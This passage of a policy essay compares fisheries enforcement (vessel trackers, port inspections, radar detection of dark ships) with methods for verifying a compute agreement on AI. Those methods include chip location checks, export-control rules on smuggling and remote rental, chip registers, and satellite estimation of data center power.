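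The immediate reason for this work is the smuggling of chips to China in breach of US export controls. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress think tank says that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it introduced in 2025. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data center chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or said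 what will happen to companies that refuse.

Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the customer installs and manages, according to TechSpot. The program sends data about the chips to an online service, which Nvidia says also uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. Voltgrid News reports that these signed checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. The tool is more like VMS than radar, but Nvidia has not promised to send the data straight to a government. It has said only that customers can use the data in audits by the bureau. If Fleet Intelligence counts as inventory software, it belongs to a category that the CSET researchers found insufficiently secure.

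Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was cautious about the tool when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said the company had developed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Congress is considering a legal requirement. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton has a bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By November, the act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

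The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the requirement is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for confirmation.

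The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism on exported chips and lets it choose from about four kinds, including on-site audits, so the result would not necessarily be timed replies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect one and move its chips beforehand. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the objection is sound, because a scheduled inspection has the same weakness as a satellite that always passes at the same hour.

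Investigators would also have to act on the results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. A chip that responds from the wrong country, or stops responding, is a lead, like an unmatched radar detection, and is of little use if investigators have no time to follow it up.

### A known location and an unknown use

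Signed, timed replies would remove the easiest lies at sea, which are typing in another ship's number and making up a position.

| False claim | What can expose it at sea | What signed, timed replies would do for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Empty satellite image, impossible speed, receiver out of range | Limit how far away the chip can be, to about 20 miles at best |
| Copied identity | One number in two places, wrong length, inspection in port | Prevent it while the chip's key stays secret |
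| New name or flag | Comparison of registers | Make it pointless, because the key stays with the chip |
| Activity | Inspection of the catch and logbook | Nothing |

Signatures would also protect honest operators, because a rival could not fake replies from their chips the way somebody faked the warships' positions. All of this depends on the chip being secure. A capable adversary who extracted its key or otherwise tampered with it could make it appear to be somewhere else.

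Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is more realistic than holding out for chips that nobody can break into. Inspectors would then need to examine only a sample. If 5 percent of the chips at a site had been altered, checking 59 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1 percent had been altered, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance.

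Even a perfectly secure chip would show only where it was. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The critic also says that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, which is less persuasive, since an occasional timed reply would be enough to show that a chip had left the country. But the point about use is right, and it matters even more for a compute agreement, because a chip in a declared building could answer every request on time while working on a banned training run.

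Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate problem. They suggest that operators record what their chips do, and that inspectors repeat part of the recorded work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned run. This is a demanding test, because a site with 1,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 280,000 of them under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 88 percent of the site's chip-hours, or almost 99 percent at a site with 10,000 chips.

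A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone trying to cheat, because they were made for finding faults and the chip's own control software can reach them. Relying on them would be a little like relying on an identity number that a ship's crew typed in. A stronger design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which would use up an allowance as the chip worked and need a new license when it ran out. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Nobody has built a working prototype, and an estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If chipmakers had started in 2026, inspectors could not have relied on such counters before about 2032.

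## Mandatory trackers, port inspections and control of the chip supply

Fisheries authorities also make vessel owners report on themselves. To get permission to fish or use a port, an owner may have to install a tracker, take an observer on board, keep a logbook and let inspectors see the catch. Proposals for verifying an AI agreement involve a similar bargain, and add control over the supply of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. How well this would work depends on what happens when an owner or a government stops cooperating.

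### Trackers, observers and licenses

The license makes the other measures enforceable. A coastal state can keep a foreign boat out of its EEZ unless the owner accepts a VMS tracker, a logbook and sometimes an observer. If the tracker then stops transmitting, that alone violates the license, so officials don't have to prove that the crew was fishing illegally.

A VMS tracker typically sends a position every hour or two to the fisheries authority of the ship's flag state. Other governments see the data only if a rule or an agreement gives them access. A coastal state can require foreign boats to report to it while they are in its zone, and some regional fisheries organizations receive the positions of boats on the high seas.

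An observer records what the crew catches, which a tracker can't do. In the tropical western and central Pacific, tuna purse seiners must normally carry an observer on every trip, while longliners need one for only about 5 percent of their fishing. Crews know when an observer is on board, so the observed fishing may not be typical of the rest. The job is dangerous because observers live for weeks among the people they report on. Keith Davis, an American observer, disappeared from a cargo ship off Peru in 2015.

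A few governments have made their VMS data public. Indonesia began in 2017 and Peru in 2018, both through Global Fishing Watch's online map. Neighboring countries, journalists and fish buyers can check on the fleet and the ministry that is supposed to police it. The data also help analysts recognize licensed boats that aren't broadcasting on AIS, as French officials did around Crozet and Kerguelen.

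Fishing companies object that published tracks would reveal their best grounds to rivals, and live positions could help pirates. Delaying publication by a few weeks would address the piracy risk but only partly protect the companies' grounds, since a good ground may still be good next season. Laws can also be an obstacle. American fisheries law, for example, treats VMS data as confidential. Some governments still want more openness, and in 2026 sixteen countries adopted the Mombasa Declaration, which relies on transparency to fight IUU fishing (Sturgeon, 2026, *How Shining a Light on Ships Could Help Solve Illegal Fishing*).

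### Port inspections

The Agreement on Port State Measures, a treaty in force since 2016, targets illegal fishing at port, because even a vessel that has switched off every transmitter has to land its catch somewhere. Before a foreign fishing vessel enters port, its captain must identify the ship and report its licenses and the fish on board. Officials can then let it in, refuse it, or let it in only for inspection. If they find that it fished illegally, they deny it the use of the port, so it can't land its catch, transfer it to another ship or refuel. Being refused can ruin a vessel's fishing trip, and officials don't have to chase it at sea or hold a trial.

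The treaty has 85 parties covering 111 countries, about three-quarters of the world's coastal states, according to *中国加入港口国措施协定首年履约情况在沪公布* (Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The European Union counts as one party. China joined in 2025 and in its first year designated 23 ports, organized inspections of foreign vessels and instructed its own distant-water fleet on accepting inspections abroad.

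The treaty is weaker than its membership figures suggest. Captains choose where to land, so inspections in three-quarters of coastal states may catch much less than three-quarters of the illegal fish. Transshipment also lets illegal catch reach port on a different ship. And the treaty applies only to foreign vessels, so it does not cover a Chinese-registered trawler that fishes off North Korea and lands its squid in China.

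Inspectors also need another record to compare with the logbook. If the flag state won't share its VMS data and the ship had its AIS off, an officer inspecting 200 tons of squid at the dock has only the captain's account of where it was caught.

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, called the treaty a success on its tenth anniversary. But FAO led the drafting, and the treaty's effect on fishing is hard to measure. If a port turns no ships away, inspections may have deterred offenders from going there, or officials may not be checking for them.

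### Two studies of fishing in protected areas

Marine protected areas are a better test of whether crews obey a rule, because researchers can use radar to look for boats inside them. In July 2025 *Science* published two such tests, whose results seem to conflict. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found very few industrial fishing vessels. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, found them in nearly half of the areas they examined. Both teams combined AIS data with the kind of radar detections Paolo and colleagues had used.

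| | Raynor and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 1,380 that ban industrial fishing; radar results mainly from 455 with frequent images | 6,021 coastal areas with many levels of protection |
| Years | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
| Main result | One fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers, a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters | Fishing vessels in 47 percent of areas |
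| Fishing vessels on radar but not on AIS | Almost 90 percent | 67 percent |

Beckwith gives the figure of 6,021 in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, while two members of the second team refer to "more than 3,000" areas.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as protected. Raynor and colleagues included only areas that ban industrial fishing. Seguin and colleagues sorted areas by the categories of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which describe an area's management goals. Many of their areas allow industrial fishing, so a trawler there may be fishing legally. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that 80 percent of marine protected areas in the European Union do not prohibit industrial activities. Raynor (2025) writes in *We tracked illegal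 fishing in marine protected areas* that detections were about eight times as common in the broader set of areas as in areas with a ban.

The two headline results also measure different things. The 47 percent is the share of areas where radar found at least one fishing vessel in three years. Areas with a ban look worse by that measure. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that radar found no vessels in 25 percent of the 455 well-photographed areas with a ban, so radar found at least one in the other 75 percent over five years. But a large area that satellites photograph often will eventually have a ship in it, perhaps one only passing through. Density is the better measure, and the bans look good by it. Only seven areas had vessels on more than half of the days with images.

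UC Santa Barbara's account also includes a weaker argument for the bans. When the researchers added every area with at least one radar image, the share without detections rose from 25 to 42 percent. That implies about 154 of the 183 added areas had none. But the added areas had fewer images, so the radar had less chance of finding a ship in them.

Neither study shows that the bans themselves kept the boats away. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its category did, and they suspect that governments choose waters that few people want to fish. France, for instance, announced in June 2025 that it would ban bottom trawling in 4 percent of the waters around its mainland, but nearly all of that area is deep water where trawling was already illegal. Raynor acknowledges that her team can't tell whether the bans are well enforced or cover places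 where little fishing happened anyway.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare waters closed by a ban with similar waters that stayed open, both before and after the ban. Raynor mentions one promising case, Costa Rica's Cocos Island National Park, where evidence of illegal fishing fell substantially after authorities introduced satellite and radar tracking. But that is only one park, and she doesn't compare it with similar waters elsewhere.

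Ships that enter strictly protected areas are harder to track than most. Seguin and colleagues found that 80 percent of detections in the strictest category matched no AIS track, compared with 67 percent overall. A ban that drove out half of the broadcasting ships and none of the dark ones would raise the untracked share from 67 to about 80 percent, so bans may mainly deter crews whose ships can be tracked. Another possible explanation is that the strictest areas happen to lie in regions where few boats carry AIS.

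In a commentary on both studies, Boris Worm describes many protected areas as "paper parks", which governments set up quickly without strong rules or the capacity to manage them. A compute agreement could have the same problem. If 40 countries with no large data centers signed a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would find almost perfect compliance, but the ban would have changed nothing. Useful evidence of the ban's effect would come from the few countries that would otherwise have trained such models.

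### Six layers of verification for AI

Baker and colleagues' plan for an AI agreement starts with declarations, much as a fishing license does. Companies would declare the large computing clusters they own and what they run on them. A large cluster here has thousands of advanced chips, far more than the 16 in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would check the declarations by up to six methods, called layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others if fully built.

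The table's last column is partly an inference. Baker and colleagues write that intelligence work may succeed without the monitored state's cooperation, and that whistleblower programs can run without it but lose important features.

| Layer | How it would work | If the monitored state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they have run | Mostly fails |
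| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Fails |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Fails |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Weaker |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Fails |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | May still work |

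Chip security could still work after a refusal only if the manufacturer had built in a lock that blocks unapproved work and nobody could remove it. The chips would then be useless for a banned training run, even in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues consider such locks a serious technical challenge. They also worry that whoever controls the lock could misuse it to shut down another country's computers, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

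Suppose, hypothetically, that each layer independently has a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation. All six together would expose 98 percent of violations. If only intelligence remained after a refusal, it would expose half.

But a state can't refuse inspectors in secret. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a breach, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that an uncooperative country has something to hide. A government that wants to cheat undetected therefore has to keep cooperating and hope that the inspectors miss something. This makes the layers that need consent worth having, even though a state could end them at any time.

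The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of chips as mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. If chips had a flaw that software couldn't fix, inspectors might need the owners to replace them. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians could avoid this by adding separate taps and sensors to existing chips, but precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

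The layers that depend on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, could start sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With a hand-picked group of 20, it would be 18 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed to build a model. That would make these layers less reliable as the models became more powerful.

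Even excellent sensors in declared data centers would do little good if a government that wanted to break the agreement could easily run an undeclared one. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The checks could exempt people who own only a few chips. Baker and colleagues think a register of individual chips would make the checks easier but is not strictly necessary.

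### Ports and chip factories

Chip inspectors would have far fewer sites to monitor than fisheries inspectors. Boats can land fish in thousands of places, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Chinese companies make AI chips too, so an agreement that covered China would also need inspectors in Chinese factories, and China would have to let them in.

In other ways, fishing boats are easier to inspect than chips. A boat returns to port after every trip, so an officer who misses one illegal catch may find a later one. A chip leaves the factory once and can then work for years, so if nobody records where it went, inspectors may not get another chance to check it.

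Port inspectors also see the catch, whereas the product of a training run is a file that never has to pass through a port. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, for instance, would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each, and the owner could send them abroad over the internet. A chip register is therefore more like a register of fishing boats than an inspection of the catch.

### Smuggled chips

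The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Its experience gives a rough idea of how well a government can control the supply when the receiving country doesn't help.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. The evidence covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

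Trade statistics give some idea of the scale of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, since the US controls are not law in China. As in the search for dark vessels, a mismatch between records can also have innocent causes. Customs offices may value goods differently or disagree about which country a shipment came from.

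Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair as a share of the market, but smuggling that hardly affects Nvidia's sales could still defeat a limit on training. At $30,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of each server. That is about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but the missing servers might hold enough for eight simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at about 12,000 H100s each.

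The comparison with a treaty is imperfect, because China never agreed to the American controls. A government that joined a compute agreement would have to register imported chips, and its customs officers could help find smugglers. But if that government wanted the chips itself, inspectors would be in much the same position as American officials are now.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on a data center in another country. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and may have smuggled some chips into China. He estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing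 power. If he is right, a count of chips lawfully delivered to China would miss almost half of that power.

Renting computing power was generally legal until recently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing sold as a service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipments.

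The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that takes account of both speed and precision:

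total processing performance = trillion operations per second × bits per number

An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That may be reasonable for slowing China's largest developers, but it is high by the standards of the MIRI draft. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a customer renting just under 760 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft would ban, in about 15 days, and could match the computing used for DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days.

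The rule adds together data centers that work as one system, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips across linked buildings. It also covers later changes in use, so a data center that bought chips for local customers would need a license before turning them over to a Chinese company on that scale. But sellers and operators have to find out who their customers are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires them to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. Fisheries officers have a similar difficulty when a ship's registered owner is a shell company.

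The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion, but it exempts many US-owned users. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing to the restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

Renting chips abroad is a bigger problem for export controls than it would be for a cap on training, because export controls depend on who the customer is. A cap would apply to every large training run in a member country, whoever ordered it, so inspectors in Malaysia could stop a banned run without tracing the customer's parent company. The danger would come from countries outside the agreement, which could act like ports that don't inspect fish. Baker and colleagues suggest that states use export controls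 and energy policy to keep chips concentrated in countries that cooperate.

### Chips already sold

A register that began today could record every new chip as it left a participating factory. For the millions already in use, officials would have to work backward from sales records:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed

Nuclear inspectors do similar sums for uranium and plutonium, and they also have problems with small errors in large totals. If the records for 20.2 million chips were wrong by 1 percent, about 200,000 chips would be in doubt, enough for 16 simultaneous projects of 12,000 chips each. Records that nearly balance would therefore not rule out a large secret project.

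Checking individual chips would help more. Inspectors could pick serial numbers from the sales records and ask each buyer to produce the chip or show who has it now. If 100,000 of the 20.2 million chips had gone missing, a random sample of about 600 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would have to check about 500,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one of the 120 needed for a 10^24 FLOP run over 100 days. Sampling could therefore reveal large-scale smuggling with fairly few checks, but it would be close to useless against a small diversion unless inspectors already knew which buyers to suspect. Some of the missing chips would also turn out to be broken or resold without paperwork.

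Baker and colleagues accept that chips already sold would be a challenge, though they think inspectors could perhaps confirm the location and owner of many of them. Chips held by large cloud companies would be the easiest to trace, since these companies bought in bulk and kept accounts. For chips that have secure keys, timing their replies to queries could help confirm their approximate location. The hardest to trace would be chips that passed through several resellers and smuggled chips, for which the last accurate record may be an invoice in Malaysia.

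Over time, unregistered chips might make up a smaller share of the world's computing capacity and still become more dangerous. If that capacity doubled every year and every new chip were registered, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, even if none of them failed. But better algorithms would make each old chip more useful. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, after three years one chip could do work that takes 27 chips today. Even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could then do work that would take about 20,000 chips today.

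States could shorten this period by giving owners a reason to register their chips. Port officials can refuse fuel and repairs to a ship that fished illegally, and chipmakers could refuse repairs, spare parts and software updates for unregistered chips. That would probably persuade companies that had only neglected the paperwork to register. It would have less effect on a government with its own engineers and a stock of spare chips.

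## Large data centers seen from above

Analysts can study satellite images of a data center without its owner's cooperation, whereas chip registers and sales records are only as reliable as the people who keep them. The largest AI sites are easy to see once an analyst knows where to look. Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion, under construction in Louisiana, at about 11 square kilometers. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, covers 0.39 square kilometers. Analysts can use images of sites like these to estimate how much power a data center can use and, less reliably, how many chips it holds.

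### What an overhead image shows

AI chips use so much power in so little space that much of the equipment for cooling them has to stand outdoors. One Nvidia rack with 72 chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone can't remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out to chillers or cooling towers. The site also needs a substation, where power arrives from the grid, and diesel generators in case the grid fails.

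The table describes how these features look from above. It draws mainly on *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's catalog wrote the report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
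|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, often with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has trucks and loading areas along its edges |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and thin steel frames | It may serve a neighbor; in China and the UAE it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | They look much like shipping containers |
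| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | Air-cooled condensers can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | The fans show up only in very sharp images |

Most of this equipment is visible at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or better. The free Sentinel-2 images that Global Fishing Watch uses for ships have 10-meter pixels. The main buildings at Colossus cover about 700 of those pixels, but even a large cooling fan is smaller than one pixel.

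Sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one set covering all the land in the United States, about 9.1 million square kilometers, would cost roughly $140 million. A government could afford that, but researchers mostly buy images of places they already suspect. Cloud is also an obstacle in rainy regions. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) cites a study of Sentinel-2 in which more frequent passes did not necessarily produce more cloud-free images.

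### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The next step gives the power available to the computers and their networks, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

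The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts the towers' combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by standard conversions is about 212 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's figure. Epoch AI assumes that a Google building's peak power is 1.2 times what its computers use, and that its cooling capacity lies between those two amounts. The computers could therefore use roughly 175 to 210 megawatts.

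A further division gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other hardware)

For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.74. If each chip used a hypothetical 1,000 watts, the Omaha building could hold about 100,000 to 120,000 of them. To convert this count to H100-equivalents, the analysts multiply it by the speed of one chip and divide by the speed of an H100.

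Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. The estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit those reference figures, so the comparison is not an independent test. Another Epoch AI analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for a 100-megawatt site means an estimate between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

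Confusing types of cooler can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use that much power. A misidentification that led to a plausible estimate would be harder to notice.

### What the catalog covers

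Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub launched with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The 15 percent figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite dates from that launch. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch AI now covers 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

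As of December 3, 2026, the group estimates that its catalog includes 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The catalog therefore probably leaves out 21 to 70 percent of that capacity. Some of the missing sites may be easy to find, because the group began with the United States and mostly skips data centers that opened before 2024. The group knows more about who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the group traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading chips, or 78 percent, to an owning company.

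Many of the sites that Epoch AI may miss are smaller than 100 megawatts, but 100 megawatts is very large by the standards of a treaty. The 12,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 12 megawatts, at roughly one kilowatt per chip.

Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI can't estimate its power by counting them. The group can sometimes recognize these buildings by their shape. It expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

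### Ajman and the unfinished steelwork

The FAS report checks company announcements against images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the region's largest data center builder, announced the project in October 2024. It was to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing yet | Two construction clearings |
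| October 2024 | Work has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | The steel structures are complete; the initial phase will finish in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations, 18 days before the announcement |
| May and June 2025 | | What look like concrete slabs going down on the foundations |
| August 2025 | | A metal framework close to completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
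| November 2025 | | A roof well on its way |

The first announcement was accurate about the start of work, and a free image with 10-meter pixels, taken the day before the announcement, was enough to confirm it. The opening date was less certain, because Khazna had promised to complete this data center in 15 months and most take 18 to 30.

The claim about the steelwork looks wrong. FAS relies mostly on the April image, which leaves 18 days for builders to have made progress. The summer images are better evidence because they show foundation work after the steel was supposedly complete. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as FAS concedes. A treaty could reduce such disputes by defining each stage of construction that owners must report.

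A treaty inspector would worry about understated rather than exaggerated progress, but the method can detect both. If a state declared that a site had stopped growing, the same kind of image sequence could show a new roof.

### Colossus and its gas turbines

At Colossus, the question was how much power the site used and where it came from. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published an annotated image that gave one new substation's capacity as 150 megawatts. A third substation of about the same size appeared later. FAS infers that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matches the utility's plans. The utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts in May 2025, months before the image that the report uses, so this was not a blind test.

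Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment and estimated a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published expected capacity of 300 megawatts, but it is wide. An operator who declared 300 megawatts and secretly ran another 12, enough for the 12,000-chip project above, would add only 4 percent. Counting fans could not reveal a difference that small, so overhead images are a poor way to find undeclared chips inside a declared site.

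Counting separate objects works better. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35, which FAS calls a clear violation of the company's permitting rights. After residents complained, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12.

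The case resembles an unmatched radar detection at sea, in that an outside observer counted more turbines than a public record listed. Unlike in most dark-vessel cases, the extra turbines had a known owner at a known address who needed permission to keep operating. But the photographs were taken from an airplane. A hostile state can refuse to let aircraft fly over its territory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, whereas it can't keep satellites away. FAS argues that an observer could also have counted the turbines from satellite images, and the October image supports this.

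A count of twelve turbines on one site also leaves out the company's power plants elsewhere. For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's notes in 404 Media. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has since grown to 946 megawatts of IT power.

### Following a known site and finding a new one

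In both cases the analysts already knew the site's location. FAS argues that images work well for tracking construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown data centers, because even large ones may look too generic. The Ajman site was visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, but nobody would have had much reason to pick out two patches of cleared desert beside a housing development.

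Epoch AI, by contrast, argues that large AI data centers are hard to hide, since a building with giant chillers beside it is probably a data center. The two views are compatible, because an analyst who looks closely at the right building has a good chance of recognizing it but first has to find it among millions.

Satellite images can reveal new data centers when other information has narrowed the search to a county or a business park. The New York Times had reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's analysts had read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across unlisted Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

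Radar searches at sea can start with much less information. Paolo and colleagues could discard nearly all of an image because it was dark water, and they separated fixed structures from passing ships by taking the median of many images. On land, that median would also keep every other building, and each part of a data center can also be found at other kinds of sites. Warehouses have large pale roofs, factories have substations, and hospitals have chillers.

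Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need large cooling towers or chillers. This combination is unusual, so it can shorten the list of candidates. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But that 3 percent is still more than 150,000 of nearly 5.9 million buildings. The towers at a 10-megawatt data center would stand in tall groups on the ground, unlike the smaller rooftop units on some ordinary buildings. This difference should rule out many of the 150,000, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt data center looks like that of a supermarket or a hotel.

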